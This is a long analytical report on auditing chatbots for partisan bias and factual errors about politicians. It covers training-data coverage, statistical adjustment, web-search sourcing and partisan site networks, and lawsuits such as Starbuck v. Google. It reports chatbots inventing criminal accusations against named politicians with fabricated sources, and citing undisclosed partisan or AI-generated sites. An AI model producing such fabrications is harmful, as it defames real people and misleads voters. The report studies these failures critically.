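The older models' worst-case scores were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The test measures how a model responds to the user's slant, so this result doesn't show that the models treat Democratic politicians better.

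OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. This figure is hard to interpret because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, for instance, the rate among those could be nearly 1%. The test left out web search.

#### What the tests omit about individuals

Neither company published scores for individual politicians or compared how its models describe Democrats and Republicans in office. A model could write equally good essays for and against a tax cut and still describe one party's senators more coldly. The tests don't measure fabrications either. Anthropic's grader counts accuracy as one part of helpfulness in explanations and analysis, but it has no reference source to check against, so a well-written answer containing an invented criminal conviction could pass.

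An auditor could adapt the paired prompts by asking for the strongest criticisms of two senators instead of two policies. The scoring would then need to change, because an accurate chatbot will have stronger evidence against a senator who took bribes than against one with a clean record, and a grader looking for equally persuasive answers would fail that pair. The auditor could choose senators with similar records, or give the chatbot the same invented record for both and change only the name.

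## Unequal coverage in the training data

A party gap can arise because a model has seen less text about some politicians than about others. To test this explanation, an auditor has to measure coverage, the amount of text about each politician.

### Why models know less about obscure people

A model learns a fact better the more often it appears in the training text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured this effect in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), using trivia questions such as where the poet Dante was born. For each question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, in this case Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model, answered 25% of questions correctly when the count was about 10 documents and more than 55% when it was about 10,000.

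Two checks suggest that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. Human annotators, who could read the relevant background text, did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model without them. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many documents, which is good evidence that models learn the facts from those documents.

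Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured a subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. GPT-3 answered 35% of their 14,000 questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. A much smaller model got 15% of those 4,000 right, so the larger model did better mostly on popular subjects. Popularity made little difference when the question asked for a country, because models can often guess the country from a name. Similarly, a model may guess a senator's party from the state.

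The GPTKB audit of GPT-4.1 seems to contradict these results. Fewer of the subjects in later rounds of questions had a Wikidata entry, but Ghosh and colleagues found the model's statements about as accurate as in the early rounds. One possible reason is that the audit left open which facts GPT-4.1 would state, whereas the earlier studies fixed the questions. With open questions, the model may output only the few facts about an obscure person that it can get right, so an audit that asks for open biographies may miss a coverage effect that fixed questions would reveal. The researchers also checked only about 100 statements per round, so each round's accuracy could be off by eight or nine percentage points.

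### Stored facts that models fail to recall

Newer models have stored far more rare facts, but they often fail to produce them when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to where the fact appeared and had it supply the fact. To test recall, they asked four questions without that text. Two reversed the fact, for example by asking which band played its first concert at a certain club instead of where the band first played. The model passed only if it was right more often than wrong on each of the four.

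GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. The results for Gemini 3 Pro show how much harder it was to recall facts from rarely viewed pages:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least-viewed fifth | Most-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without thinking | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled with thinking | about 83% | about 96% |

Thinking, the reasoning text that a model generates before it answers, helps most with rare facts. The same chatbot could therefore show a larger party gap in a fast mode than in a thinking mode. An auditor should test the modes that voters use and report the results for each mode separately.

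Recall also depends on the form of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text, and 74% when the question reversed it. "Which college did Senator Smith attend?" may therefore be easier than "Which senator attended this college?" In multiple-choice tests, however, reversed questions were no harder for most models, so a multiple-choice audit could miss recall failures that users would encounter.

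All the facts in the study came from Wikipedia. Many candidates for state office have no article there, and models may never have stored the facts about them.

### How coverage alone creates a party gap

Suppose a chatbot makes errors on 2% of questions about famous politicians and 20% of questions about obscure ones, whatever their party. An audit samples mostly famous politicians from Party A and mostly obscure ones from Party B:

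| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Famous politicians in the sample | 80% | 40% |
| Error rate, famous politicians | 2% | 2% |
| Error rate, obscure politicians | 20% | 20% |
| Overall error rate | 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6% | 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.8% |

The chatbot is wrong more than twice as often about Party B's politicians, a gap of 7.2 points, even though its accuracy doesn't differ by party among famous politicians or among obscure ones.

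Unequal coverage can also hide a real difference. If the error rates for Party B were 1% for famous politicians and 9% for obscure ones, its overall rate would be 5.8%, almost the same as Party A's. Yet at each level of fame, the error rate for Party B's politicians would be about half the rate for Party A's.

### What the training text contained

Thin coverage is only one source of error. Ravichander and colleagues sorted the false statements in HALoGEN by what the training text contained. The examples and remedies in this table show how their three types would apply to an imaginary senator:

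| In the training text | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The correct fact | Articles name the senator's law school, but the model names another | Thinking, or further training in recalling facts |
| A wrong fact, or a true one that misleads out of context | Websites repeat a false story about an arrest | Removing false text, or checking answers against reliable records |
| Neither | No document names the law school, and the model guesses | Supplying a document, or training the model to say it doesn't know |

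One error can fit both of the first two rows. Ravichander and colleagues give the example of training text that contains both accurate reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and claims from conspiracy websites that he was born in Kenya.

They applied this scheme to errors about US senators' education. The models were asked whether any senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the right answer was always "no". When a Llama model wrongly named a senator, C4, a public collection of web text, commonly contained a Wikipedia article with that senator's correct education. The Llama models had therefore probably seen the right fact but still answered wrongly. This may be partly because the questions went from the college to the senator, the reversed direction that Calderon and colleagues found harder.

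The researchers used C4 as a stand-in because the Llama models' full training data is not public. They also attributed an error to a false claim in the data only if a sample of ten documents supported it, so they may have missed some false claims. Senators get much more coverage than most politicians, so a test of state legislators would probably find more guesses.

A model could have the same error rate for two parties for different reasons. If most errors about Party A came from false stories and most errors about Party B were guesses, adding accurate biographies of Party B's politicians to the training text would reduce only the errors about Party B. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) describes a system that helps a model with facts it has rarely seen by finding a relevant document in the model's own training data and supplying it along with the question. This substantially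 improved answers to questions with few matching documents.

### Measuring coverage

No single measure shows how much a model could have learned about a politician. The main options are:

| Measure | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in an open collection that mention both the politician and the fact | Text the model could have learned the fact from | Most companies keep their training data secret, so the count is an estimate |
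| Wikipedia page views | Public interest in the person | Misses people without an article, and jumps at elections |
| Length of the Wikipedia article | How much editors have written | A long article may still omit the fact in question |
| Search volume | Public interest, including in people without an article | Mixes up people who share a name |

Document counts are the measure of coverage closest to the cause. Kandpal and colleagues found that five open text collections largely agreed on which trivia facts were common and which were rare, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. A company's private collection may well follow a similar order, although trivia questions mostly concern better-known subjects than state legislators. The count needs to cover documents that mention both the politician and the fact, since a senator's name may appear in 50,000 documents, only two of which mention the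 senator's law school. In the same study, among facts with fewer than five such documents, the number of documents that mentioned only the subject did not predict accuracy.

To produce these counts, Kandpal and colleagues needed about three weeks on a 128-core machine to process 2.1 terabytes of text, and only about 60% of the documents they checked by hand were relevant. Page views are free and quick to collect, but the totals depend on the dates chosen. Agarwal, Redi and colleagues (2020) studied the 650 British MPs elected in 2017 in *Wikipedia and Westminster* and found very large peaks in views around the Brexit referendum and the 2017 election. An auditor can average the views over several years, ending at the model's training cutoff. Otherwise, a recent scandal would make a politician look well covered even though none of the new text is in the training data.

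Politicians who recently took office pose a similar problem. Editors created 60% of the MPs' articles in general election years, mostly soon after the MP first won a seat. A newcomer's article may therefore be long today even if none of it was in the model's training data. Coverage may also be thin for the last months before the training cutoff. In GPT-4.1's recorded facts, the number of deaths dated 2024 falls steeply towards the reported June cutoff, probably because much of the writing about an event appears later.

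When politicians share a name, a simple count of that name includes text about all of them. Haider and colleagues linked Bundestag speakers to Wikidata by searching for the name and party together, then the name among Bundestag members, then the name alone, and they resolved multiple matches by hand. An auditor can use the same steps to find the right article and its page views. Recording which politicians have a famous namesake also helps.

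Language also affects coverage. Most writing about a regional party's politicians may be in a regional language, so a count of English documents would miss it. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations*, asked 39 models in German about 4,788 policy positions of 64 German parties. The best models were right 67.1% of the time, while always answering that the party agreed with the policy would have been right 47.5% of the time. European models did no better than American or Chinese ones, so where a company is based is a poor guide to what its models know.

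Hostile coverage is harder to handle because more text does not always mean better information. If opponents have spread false stories about a politician on thousands of websites, that politician will appear well covered in a document count. The model may make many errors because of those stories, and adjusting for the amount of text would make the errors look like an effect of party. An auditor can reduce this problem by separately counting the documents that repeat known false claims.

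### Whether coverage differs by party

Wikipedia is a common source of training text, and its articles about British MPs differ by party in the news sites they cite. Agarwal and colleagues labelled each cited news site as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. In the median Labour MP's article, about 70% of the citations to left- or right-leaning sites were to left-leaning ones, compared with about 40% in the median Conservative MP's article. Citation quality did not differ significantly between parties. About 83% of the sentences that needed a source had one, according to an automated classifier. Sentences about early life and career lacked a source most often, and these contain many of the facts that an audit would check.

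Articles about obscure politicians may be slanted as well as short. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2017) estimated Wikipedia editors' politics from the articles they worked on. As the number of people editing an article grew, their average position moved towards the centre. An article with few editors is more likely to reflect one side's view, so a party with many little-known politicians could have more articles slanted for or against its members.

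Small parties have a clearer disadvantage. In a pilot test, Attia and Chudziak found that models' knowledge of minor parties in Japan and South Korea was limited and unreliable, so their main study included only the four largest parties in each country. This kept differences in knowledge from distorting their comparison of question types. An auditor who wants to know how chatbots treat small parties would have to include those parties and measure their coverage.

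#### Parties whose speech is harder to predict

*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, a June 2026 study by Paul Lerner and François Yvon, measured how well models predict texts from different parties. It used perplexity, defined as

perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) × log₂ P)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the whole text and L is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens each time.

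Lerner and Yvon tested five models, each before and after the post-training that made it an assistant. The texts were party manifestos, speeches in national parliaments and speeches in the European Parliament, in 37 languages. For the manifestos, they ranked five party families in each of ten languages by how easily the model predicted their texts, from 4 points for the easiest to 0 for the hardest. If a model favoured no family, each would average 2. For Llama 3.1 70B before post-training, social democratic parties averaged 3.3, while nationalist and radical-right parties averaged 0.4.

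In the European Parliament, the same model's perplexity was 17.7 for the main centre-left group, 17.8 for the main centre-right group and 21.7 for members outside any group. The Greens and the liberals were also harder to predict than the two largest groups. But a small Eurosceptic group, Europe of Freedom and Democracy, scored 17.9, so neither size nor distance from the centre fully explains the pattern. The pattern was almost the same in the assistant versions as in the base models, which suggests that it arises in the first stage of training.

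The models may have been trained on less text by some parties, or those parties may use more unusual language. Lerner and Yvon could not separate these explanations because they had no access to the training data. *ParliaBench* (2025), which trained models to imitate speeches by British parties, attributes success mainly to the amount of training text and the consistency of a party's ideology, though the parties did not differ significantly in how hard they were to imitate. Neither study tested facts about politicians, and a model that predicts a politician's speeches poorly could still state the politician's birthplace correctly.

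### Adjusting for coverage

An auditor can compare politicians with similar coverage by matching or stratifying. Matching pairs each politician from Party A with one from Party B who has similar page views and holds a similar office. Stratifying divides the politicians into bands by coverage, then gives each band the same weight for both parties. In the earlier example, weighting famous and obscure politicians equally gives both parties an error rate of 11%, so the gap disappears.

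Regression uses the full range of coverage instead of a few bands. If p is the chance of a wrong answer, a simple version is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × party + c × log(page views) + d × newcomer

Here "party" is 1 for Party B and 0 for Party A, and "newcomer" is 1 for someone who has just entered office. The coefficient b estimates the difference between parties among politicians with the same coverage and experience. If b is zero, the model makes errors about such politicians at the same rate in both parties. The estimate is reliable only if both parties have politicians at similar levels of coverage. If every obscure politician belongs to Party B, the regression can only extrapolate how the model would handle an obscure member of Party A.

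An inaccurate measure of coverage can leave a large false gap after adjustment. In the earlier example, suppose page views put one in five famous politicians in the obscure band and one in five obscure politicians in the famous band. The error rates would then be:

| | Party A | Party B | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled famous | 3.1% | 6.9% | 3.8 points |
| Labelled obscure | 11.0% | 17.4% | 6.4 points |

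The model still does not take party into account, but most of the original 7.2-point gap remains after adjustment. An auditor who finds such a gap should therefore repeat the analysis with other measures of coverage before concluding that the model treats the parties differently.

An auditor can test this explanation more directly by asking each question again with a short passage that contains the relevant fact. Attia and Chudziak did this with party positions, and accuracy on their four-level scale rose from 22.4% to 95.6%, so the models could use the scale once they had the facts. In a party audit, if the gap disappears when the model gets a passage for every politician, it probably comes from what the model knows or can recall; otherwise, it needs another explanation. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* reports that GPT-4o readily rejected false claims about the AfD even where its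 knowledge was weak, which suggests that some gaps would remain.

### What the adjusted and unadjusted gaps measure

Whether to adjust for coverage depends on why it differs. If the auditor happened to pick Party A's leaders and Party B's newcomers, the unadjusted gap reflects the choice of names, and a better sample would solve the problem. But party can also affect coverage. Journalists write more about a governing party because its members run ministries, and a newspaper may ignore a party that its owners dislike. Adjusting for coverage then removes part of the difference that users experience.

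An audit should therefore report both figures:

- The unadjusted gap, measured on a full roster or a random sample from it, shows how much more often the chatbot is wrong about one party's politicians as they are.
- The adjusted gap shows how much more often it is wrong about one party's politicians than about equally covered politicians from the other.

In the example, the gap is 7.2 points before adjustment and zero after it. A voter can fairly complain about the 7.2-point gap, even though the company can fairly cite the adjusted result as evidence that its model doesn't respond to party. A large adjusted gap would undermine that defence.

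The unadjusted gap gives every politician equal weight, but users ask far more often about famous ones. If 95% of users' questions about each party concerned famous politicians, users would see an error rate of 2.9% for both parties. Auditors who have data on what people ask can report this weighted figure as well. They should not adjust for features of the chatbot's answers, such as length, because those are part of how it treats each party.

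*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) shows how an adjustment can change how a gap is interpreted. The study compared American politicians' biographies on Wikipedia with those on Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model. A classifier estimated whether each sentence's writer seemed to support conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, 89% of Republicans' biographies scored as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with 53% of Democrats'. The average shift to the right was 0.126 for Republicans and 0.001 for Democrats.

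The researchers then took account of ideology, using DW-NOMINATE scores for the 1,022 politicians who had them. These scores run from about −1 for the most liberal to +1 for the most conservative. In November, the average shift followed a simple line:

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

A Democrat at −0.3 therefore has a shift of about zero, and a Republican at +0.3 has one of about 0.135. The line reproduces most of the difference between the parties without using party. Within each party, the lean of the biographies also rose about twice as steeply with ideology on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. The same was true when the researchers kept only the articles closest in length. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates ideological differences and does not favour a party.

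The measure concerns slant, not factual errors, and the classifier can't distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's positions. Ideology is also so closely tied to party in Congress that few readers would separate them. Readers will still find nearly nine in ten of the Republicans' biographies further to the right than the same politicians' biographies on Wikipedia.

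## When answers come from live web search

A chatbot that searches the web can answer questions about politicians who barely appear in its training data. Its answers then depend on the pages it finds, and those pages may be less accurate or more partisan about one party's politicians than about the other's. An auditor who records only the final answers can't tell whether a difference in error rates between the parties comes from the model or from the pages it found.

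### Four stages of a search-based answer

Suppose a user asks whether Senator Smith voted for a farm bill. The chatbot produces its answer in four stages, and a party gap can arise at any of them:

1. The model writes a search query. It might add "controversy" more often when the senator belongs to one party.
2. A search engine returns a list of pages. It might find official records for one party's senators and mostly campaign material for the other's.
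3. The model chooses which pages to use and cite. It might prefer sites that support one party.
4. The model writes a summary. It might misread pages about one party's senators more often.

Search alone can produce a sizeable gap in error rates between the parties. Suppose it finds a page with the right answer for 90% of questions about Party A's politicians and 70% of those about Party B's. For both parties, the model errs 2% of the time when it has such a page and 30% of the time when it doesn't. Its overall error rate will be 4.8% for Party A and 10.4% for Party B.

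Websites can also allow or block AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI companies. The press release *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* describes a study in which the consultancy Dewey Square Group examined whether 153 US news and political outlets allow or block 27 of these crawlers. Pressing Issues' *Biased and Bogus Sources Are Powering AI* reports the study's conclusion that models train disproportionately on right-leaning sources. But permission to crawl doesn't show what a company trained its model on, let alone what a live search returns.

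### Testing each stage

To test the stages separately, an auditor needs the search queries, the full list of returned pages and the citations. Some developer interfaces provide all of these, while consumer apps often show only the citations.

The auditor asks the same question about matched politicians and counts how often the model adds unfavourable words to its search queries for each party. Graders who have not seen the model's answer mark whether each returned page contains the right answer, a wrong answer or neither.

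Ordinary search results provide a baseline for the citations in AI answers. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard that compared the sources in AI answers with the links in traditional search results. State-controlled and state-aligned media appeared at largely similar rates in both. A party audit could make the same comparison for partisan sites. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed more than 366,000 citations and found that only 9% were to news outlets, so the audit should cover every kind of site. Graders also have to open each link and check that the page supports the statement, because fluent answers can hide citation problems, as Columbia Journalism Review's *We compared eight AI search engines. They're all bad at citing news* explains.

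To test the summary, the auditor saves the text of the returned pages, switches off live search and reruns the model on the saved pages. Any variation between runs then comes from the model. The auditor can then supply equally good pages about every politician, as in the earlier test for unequal coverage. In the example above, both error rates would fall to 2%. If a gap remained, swapping the politicians' names in the saved pages could show whether the model summarizes the same evidence differently depending on whom it is about.

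Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* tests models working from memory, with built-in web search, and with evidence the researchers selected. The models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 from memory on macro F1, which averages performance across the possible verdicts. The researchers concluded that high-quality evidence would help more than smarter models.

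Comparing several chatbots is an easier way to get a clue about whether errors come from the available web pages or from the models themselves. In a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, de la Fuente and colleagues compared chatbots' answers about voting rules with web search on. In Arizona, no model gave accurate and complete answers more than 70% of the time, and the best and worst were only 23 percentage points apart. Five of the six models gave an outdated deadline for fixing a problem with a ballot signature. The researchers attribute this pattern to a lack of current pages that a model could easily find. In Ohio, accuracy ranged from 30% to 83%, which they attribute to differences between the models.

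Likewise, if every chatbot makes the same mistake about a senator, the web pages they found are a likely cause, although the models may also share an outdated fact from training. A chatbot may not have searched at all. In the voting study, only a third of the answers without citations were complete, probably because the model had relied on memory.

### NewsGuard's audit of partisan news sites

Some political groups run what journalists call "pink slime" sites, which are websites that look like local newspapers. Tow Center's *Pink Slime* found that both progressive and conservative funders backed such sites, but the vast majority belonged to Metric Media, a network of more than 1,100 sites with ties to conservative and pro-business groups. Owners often disclose little. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) describes sites from California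 to Pennsylvania that mentioned their link to the conservative Lincoln Media only deep in their privacy policies.

NewsGuard's analysts tested whether chatbots cite such sites and published the results in Politico on September 25, 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that they gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source that the chatbot named in the text. The percentages for each chatbot fit 24 answers apiece:

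| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site | Implied number out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% | 17 |
| Copilot | 54.2% | 13 |
| Perplexity | 54.2% | 13 |
| Claude | 50.0% | 12 |
| Gemini | 41.7% | 10 |
| Meta AI | 37.5% | 9 |
| Grok | 29.2% | 7 |

With so few answers, chance could easily explain the difference between ChatGPT and Copilot, but not the one between ChatGPT and Grok.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of all answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. These shares add up to 48.2%, so it seems no answer cited sites from both sides. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks published much more often during the period. If they published three times as many articles, the chatbots cited each side at about the same rate per article, and the imbalance came from what was on the web. Even then, users would see about three answers citing a left-leaning site for every one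 citing a right-leaning site. Counting each network's articles would show how much of the difference comes from publishing volume.

NewsGuard chose prompts that involved such sites, so its audit doesn't show that nearly half of all election answers cite them. de la Fuente and colleagues found no tendency to cite partisan sources in any of the six models they tested. In answers to ordinary voter questions, 60% of citations went to government sites and about 25% to civic nonprofits. Their questions were about voting rules, for which every state publishes an official page. No government page explains which House candidate has the better plan for lowering prices, so a chatbot answering that question has to use other sources.

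NewsGuard sells ratings of news sources, so it gains if readers conclude that chatbots need source labels. Its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, displays the ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. NewsGuard's *Microsoft Copilot Case Study* (2024) describes a partnership that lets Microsoft use the ratings in Copilot, one of the seven chatbots in the audit. These commercial interests are a good reason for someone else to repeat the test, though they aren't evidence of a miscount. Politico published the audit without replicating it.

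### NPR's investigation of sites promoting Democrats

On October 30, 2026, NPR reported that ChatGPT was citing a network of supposed local news sites that promoted Democratic candidates for the House. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) summarises the investigation. NPR asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search 37 questions on October 22 and 23. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its responses, about half. Gemini never cited it, but declined to answer seven times.

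When asked which House candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and said he had the most detailed published plan. It cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site whose 16 stories were all about McCann.

The Beacon was one of ten sites that each promoted a single Democrat in a competitive House race. The security firm VisionHeight identified them as part of a group of 37 sites that mostly promoted Democrats. All but one of the 37 were registered within eight minutes of each other. The sites' design suited chatbots. They explicitly allowed many AI crawlers, presented many articles as questions and answers, and included a plain-text file listing their articles. NPR couldn't find out who ran them, but Strom (2026) blamed Democrats in *NPR Reveals Democrat Scheme to Rig AIs Into Deceiving Voters*.

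NPR's test shows that a new network can get into ChatGPT's answers quickly. It can't show whether ChatGPT favours Democratic sites, because that would require testing a similar Republican network that was equally new and equally easy for a crawler to read.

### False statements and partisan sources

A statement from a partisan source may be true. Most sites in the network NPR investigated linked to sources such as congressional voting records. If ChatGPT had used the Beacon to report one of McCann's votes correctly, an audit of factual errors should count the answer as correct and record the undisclosed partisan source separately.

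An AI model can pick up a false statement from a site that doesn't campaign for either party. The Ballot Brief, a voter guide compiled by AI agents, wrongly said that the Republican senator Jon Husted had supported a bill that passed before he took office. Copilot repeated the mistake when *The Washington Post* asked it a question, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：一个几乎没人访问的网站，如何成为AI的信息来源？* (2026). Copilot may have summarised the page faithfully, but the user still received a false statement about a Republican.

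Deliberate falsehoods spread the same way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video accusing James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas, of misconduct. This error would count as grave on the severity scale for open answers, unlike the one about Husted.

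A single failure rate does not show these differences. Forum AI's researchers found that answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", as Bloomberg Government reported. Since nearly 36% of these answers contained a factual error, at least 54% failed only on bias or source selection.

A site with articles about only one candidate can't support a comparison between candidates, such as the claim that McCann had the most detailed plan. The claim could still be true, so graders should mark it as unsupported, not false, unless they can settle it by checking the rival candidates' plans.

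### Why thinly covered races are most exposed

A new site with 16 articles has little effect on a search about the president, which also returns thousands of pages from established news organisations, but those articles may be most of what a search about a city council race finds. NPR asked ChatGPT about five Michigan city council candidates whom one site in the network covered, and ChatGPT cited that site every time.

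Researchers call a topic with little reliable information a "data void". Local politics has many data voids because, as States United's *AI and Elections* explains, the candidates on a ballot differ between states, counties and precincts. A model that relies on web search could make more errors about one party's candidates if more of them run in places without a local newspaper, or if their opponents publish more material there.

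Small voter guides also fill these gaps. Duncan and Schaul (2026), in *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, report that the Ballot Brief appeared in 22% of ChatGPT's answers about the election and 75% of Copilot's. It was one of three tiny sites that chatbots often used and that depended almost entirely on AI. A mistake on such a site can reach users of several chatbots. When Schaul and Duncan tested voter guides, they found that errors often came from websites whose incorrect information also appeared to be AI-generated.

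An auditor can count the independent news articles that the search returns for each race, then compare the parties' error rates among races with similar counts. The results should also include the unadjusted gap.

### Why results change from day to day

Pages appear and disappear, search engines change their rankings, and companies update their models. The network that NPR investigated went online on September 15, so an audit in August would have missed it. In early October, at least one of its sites ranked above Ballotpedia, an established election guide, on Google's first page of results. In NPR's tests later that month, none of the network's sites appeared on the first page. Google said it had detected a policy violation and acted.

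Claude's sources changed too. It first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits, but by the *Post*'s second round of tests it was often linking to the Ballot Brief, according to a passage quoted in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026).

The summary can change even when the source stays the same. After OpenAI responded to NPR's findings, NPR ran one query five more times. ChatGPT cited the Kalamazoo Beacon every time but called McCann's plan the most detailed in only some answers.

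An auditor should ask questions about both parties in random order during the same hours. If the auditor tests Party A on Monday and Party B on Friday, a news story published on Wednesday could affect only the answers about Party B and create an apparent gap in error rates between the parties.

### What to record

For each answer, an auditor should save:

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Date, time and time zone | Pages and rankings change |
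| Location | The search may return different local pages |
| Account, memory and earlier messages | Personal history can influence the answer |
| Model version, and whether the test used the app or the developer interface | An app may have extra instructions and filters |
| Exact prompt, settings and full answer | Small changes in wording can change the result |
| Whether the chatbot searched, and its queries | An answer from memory needs a different explanation |
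| Returned and cited pages, with copies of their text | A page may change or disappear |

de la Fuente and colleagues show how to control several of these. They set each query's location to the state in question, used no conversation history and logged the cited sources. For five of their six models they used developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards in the consumer apps, so voters might have seen different answers.

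Two former analytics chiefs of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign are behind a similar archive, Caucus AI. According to NOTUS, it stores answers from Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about candidates in each state, along with the sources used. Saved copies of the pages let other researchers rerun the model on the same evidence and check the original grades, since they can't repeat a live search from October 2026.

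## How audits are used in political disputes

Public complaints about what chatbots say about politicians often start with one damaging answer. Lawmakers, activists and advocacy groups then present it as evidence of the company's politics, sometimes without asking the chatbot the same question about anyone from the other party.

### Senator Blackburn and Google's Gemma

At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on October 29, 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, brought up Gemma, a Google language model that developers can download. Gemma had generated false claims that the conservative activist Robby Starbuck had been accused of child rape and that Blackburn had defended him. Google's representative, Markham Erickson, replied that hallucinations were a known issue and that the company was working to reduce them.

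The next day Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about a second fabrication. When asked "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma answered that a state trooper had accused her of non-consensual acts during a 1987 campaign for the Tennessee Senate. Neither the trooper nor the accusation existed, and her campaign was in 1998. Gemma also gave links to supposed news stories, but they led to error pages or unrelated articles.

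In the letter, Blackburn also alleged a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures" in Google's AI systems. She argued that the effect was the same whether Google intended it or had used biased training data. She asked the company to explain the cause, describe how it tests for political bias, and list its remedies.

Google's answer is known mainly from the response by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). Google said the false statements were hallucinations of a kind that all language models produce. It had removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models, and distinguished developer models from consumer products. Blackburn objected that developers could still use the copies they had downloaded. She also said that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, did not invent an allegation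 when asked the same question, which she took as proof that Google already knew how to prevent the error.

Gemma falsely accused Blackburn of a sex crime and made up sources to support the claim, which is a serious harm to her however the model treats other politicians. But the letter doesn't show that Gemma treats the parties differently, because both of its examples concern conservatives and it reports no test of Democrats. Even if Gemma would invent accusations against one in ten senators from each party, every known victim would be a Republican if only Republicans checked their own names. Asking the same question several times about all 100 senators would show whether Gemma invents accusations more often about one party.

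The comparison with Gemini is evidence that a better model can avoid this error. It is also some evidence against the claim of bias across Google's products, though one question about one senator can't settle that.

### Robby Starbuck's lawsuit

Starbuck sued Google for defamation in Delaware on October 22, 2025, seeking $15 million. According to PPC Land, Google first responded that his claims mostly concerned hallucinations in Bard, an earlier chatbot, and that it had addressed these in 2023. But *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) lists the 22 statements at issue, and all date from August to October 2025. They include accusations of sexual assault, a criminal record and a role in the January 6 Capitol riot. Google does not claim that any of them is true.

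Both sides accept for now that Starbuck is a public figure, so he has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were.

Starbuck had warned Google through public complaints in December 2023 and February 2024, and through letters that its legal department received on July 31 and August 12, 2025, just before the first of the 22 statements. According to the complaint, Google's chatbot also generated claims that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike.

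Google replied that Starbuck can't say that its AI habitually produces false statements and then ask the court to believe this one statement. It also argued that he had misused its tools to produce the false claims (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit*).

On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case and, according to Claims Journal (2026), left the new legal questions about AI for later. At this stage, a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's allegations as true and considers only whether he could possibly win. Adams would not rule out that the AI "can review and understand its own programming and design" and had described them accurately. The case can now proceed to discovery, where each side can demand evidence from the other, and Starbuck would eventually have to prove malice by clear and convincing evidence. In an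 earlier case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after discovery, partly because the company had warned users that its chatbot could be wrong.

The supposed confession is poor evidence of intent. A chatbot generates statements about its own design the same way it generates statements about Starbuck, and unless Google gave it access to usage records, it couldn't have counted the users. Researchers could test the confession by asking the same leading questions on behalf of a liberal activist. If the chatbot's answers also described a bias against liberals, the confession would reflect the questions. The warnings are better evidence, because they could show that Google knew about the errors and let them continue. But neglecting one conservative's complaints wouldn't show that Google handles liberals' complaints better.

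Starbuck had already brought a similar suit against Meta. The company settled in August 2025 and hired him to advise on political bias in its chatbot, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. The settlement did not determine whether Meta's chatbot treated conservatives differently.

### The Media Research Center's reports on Google

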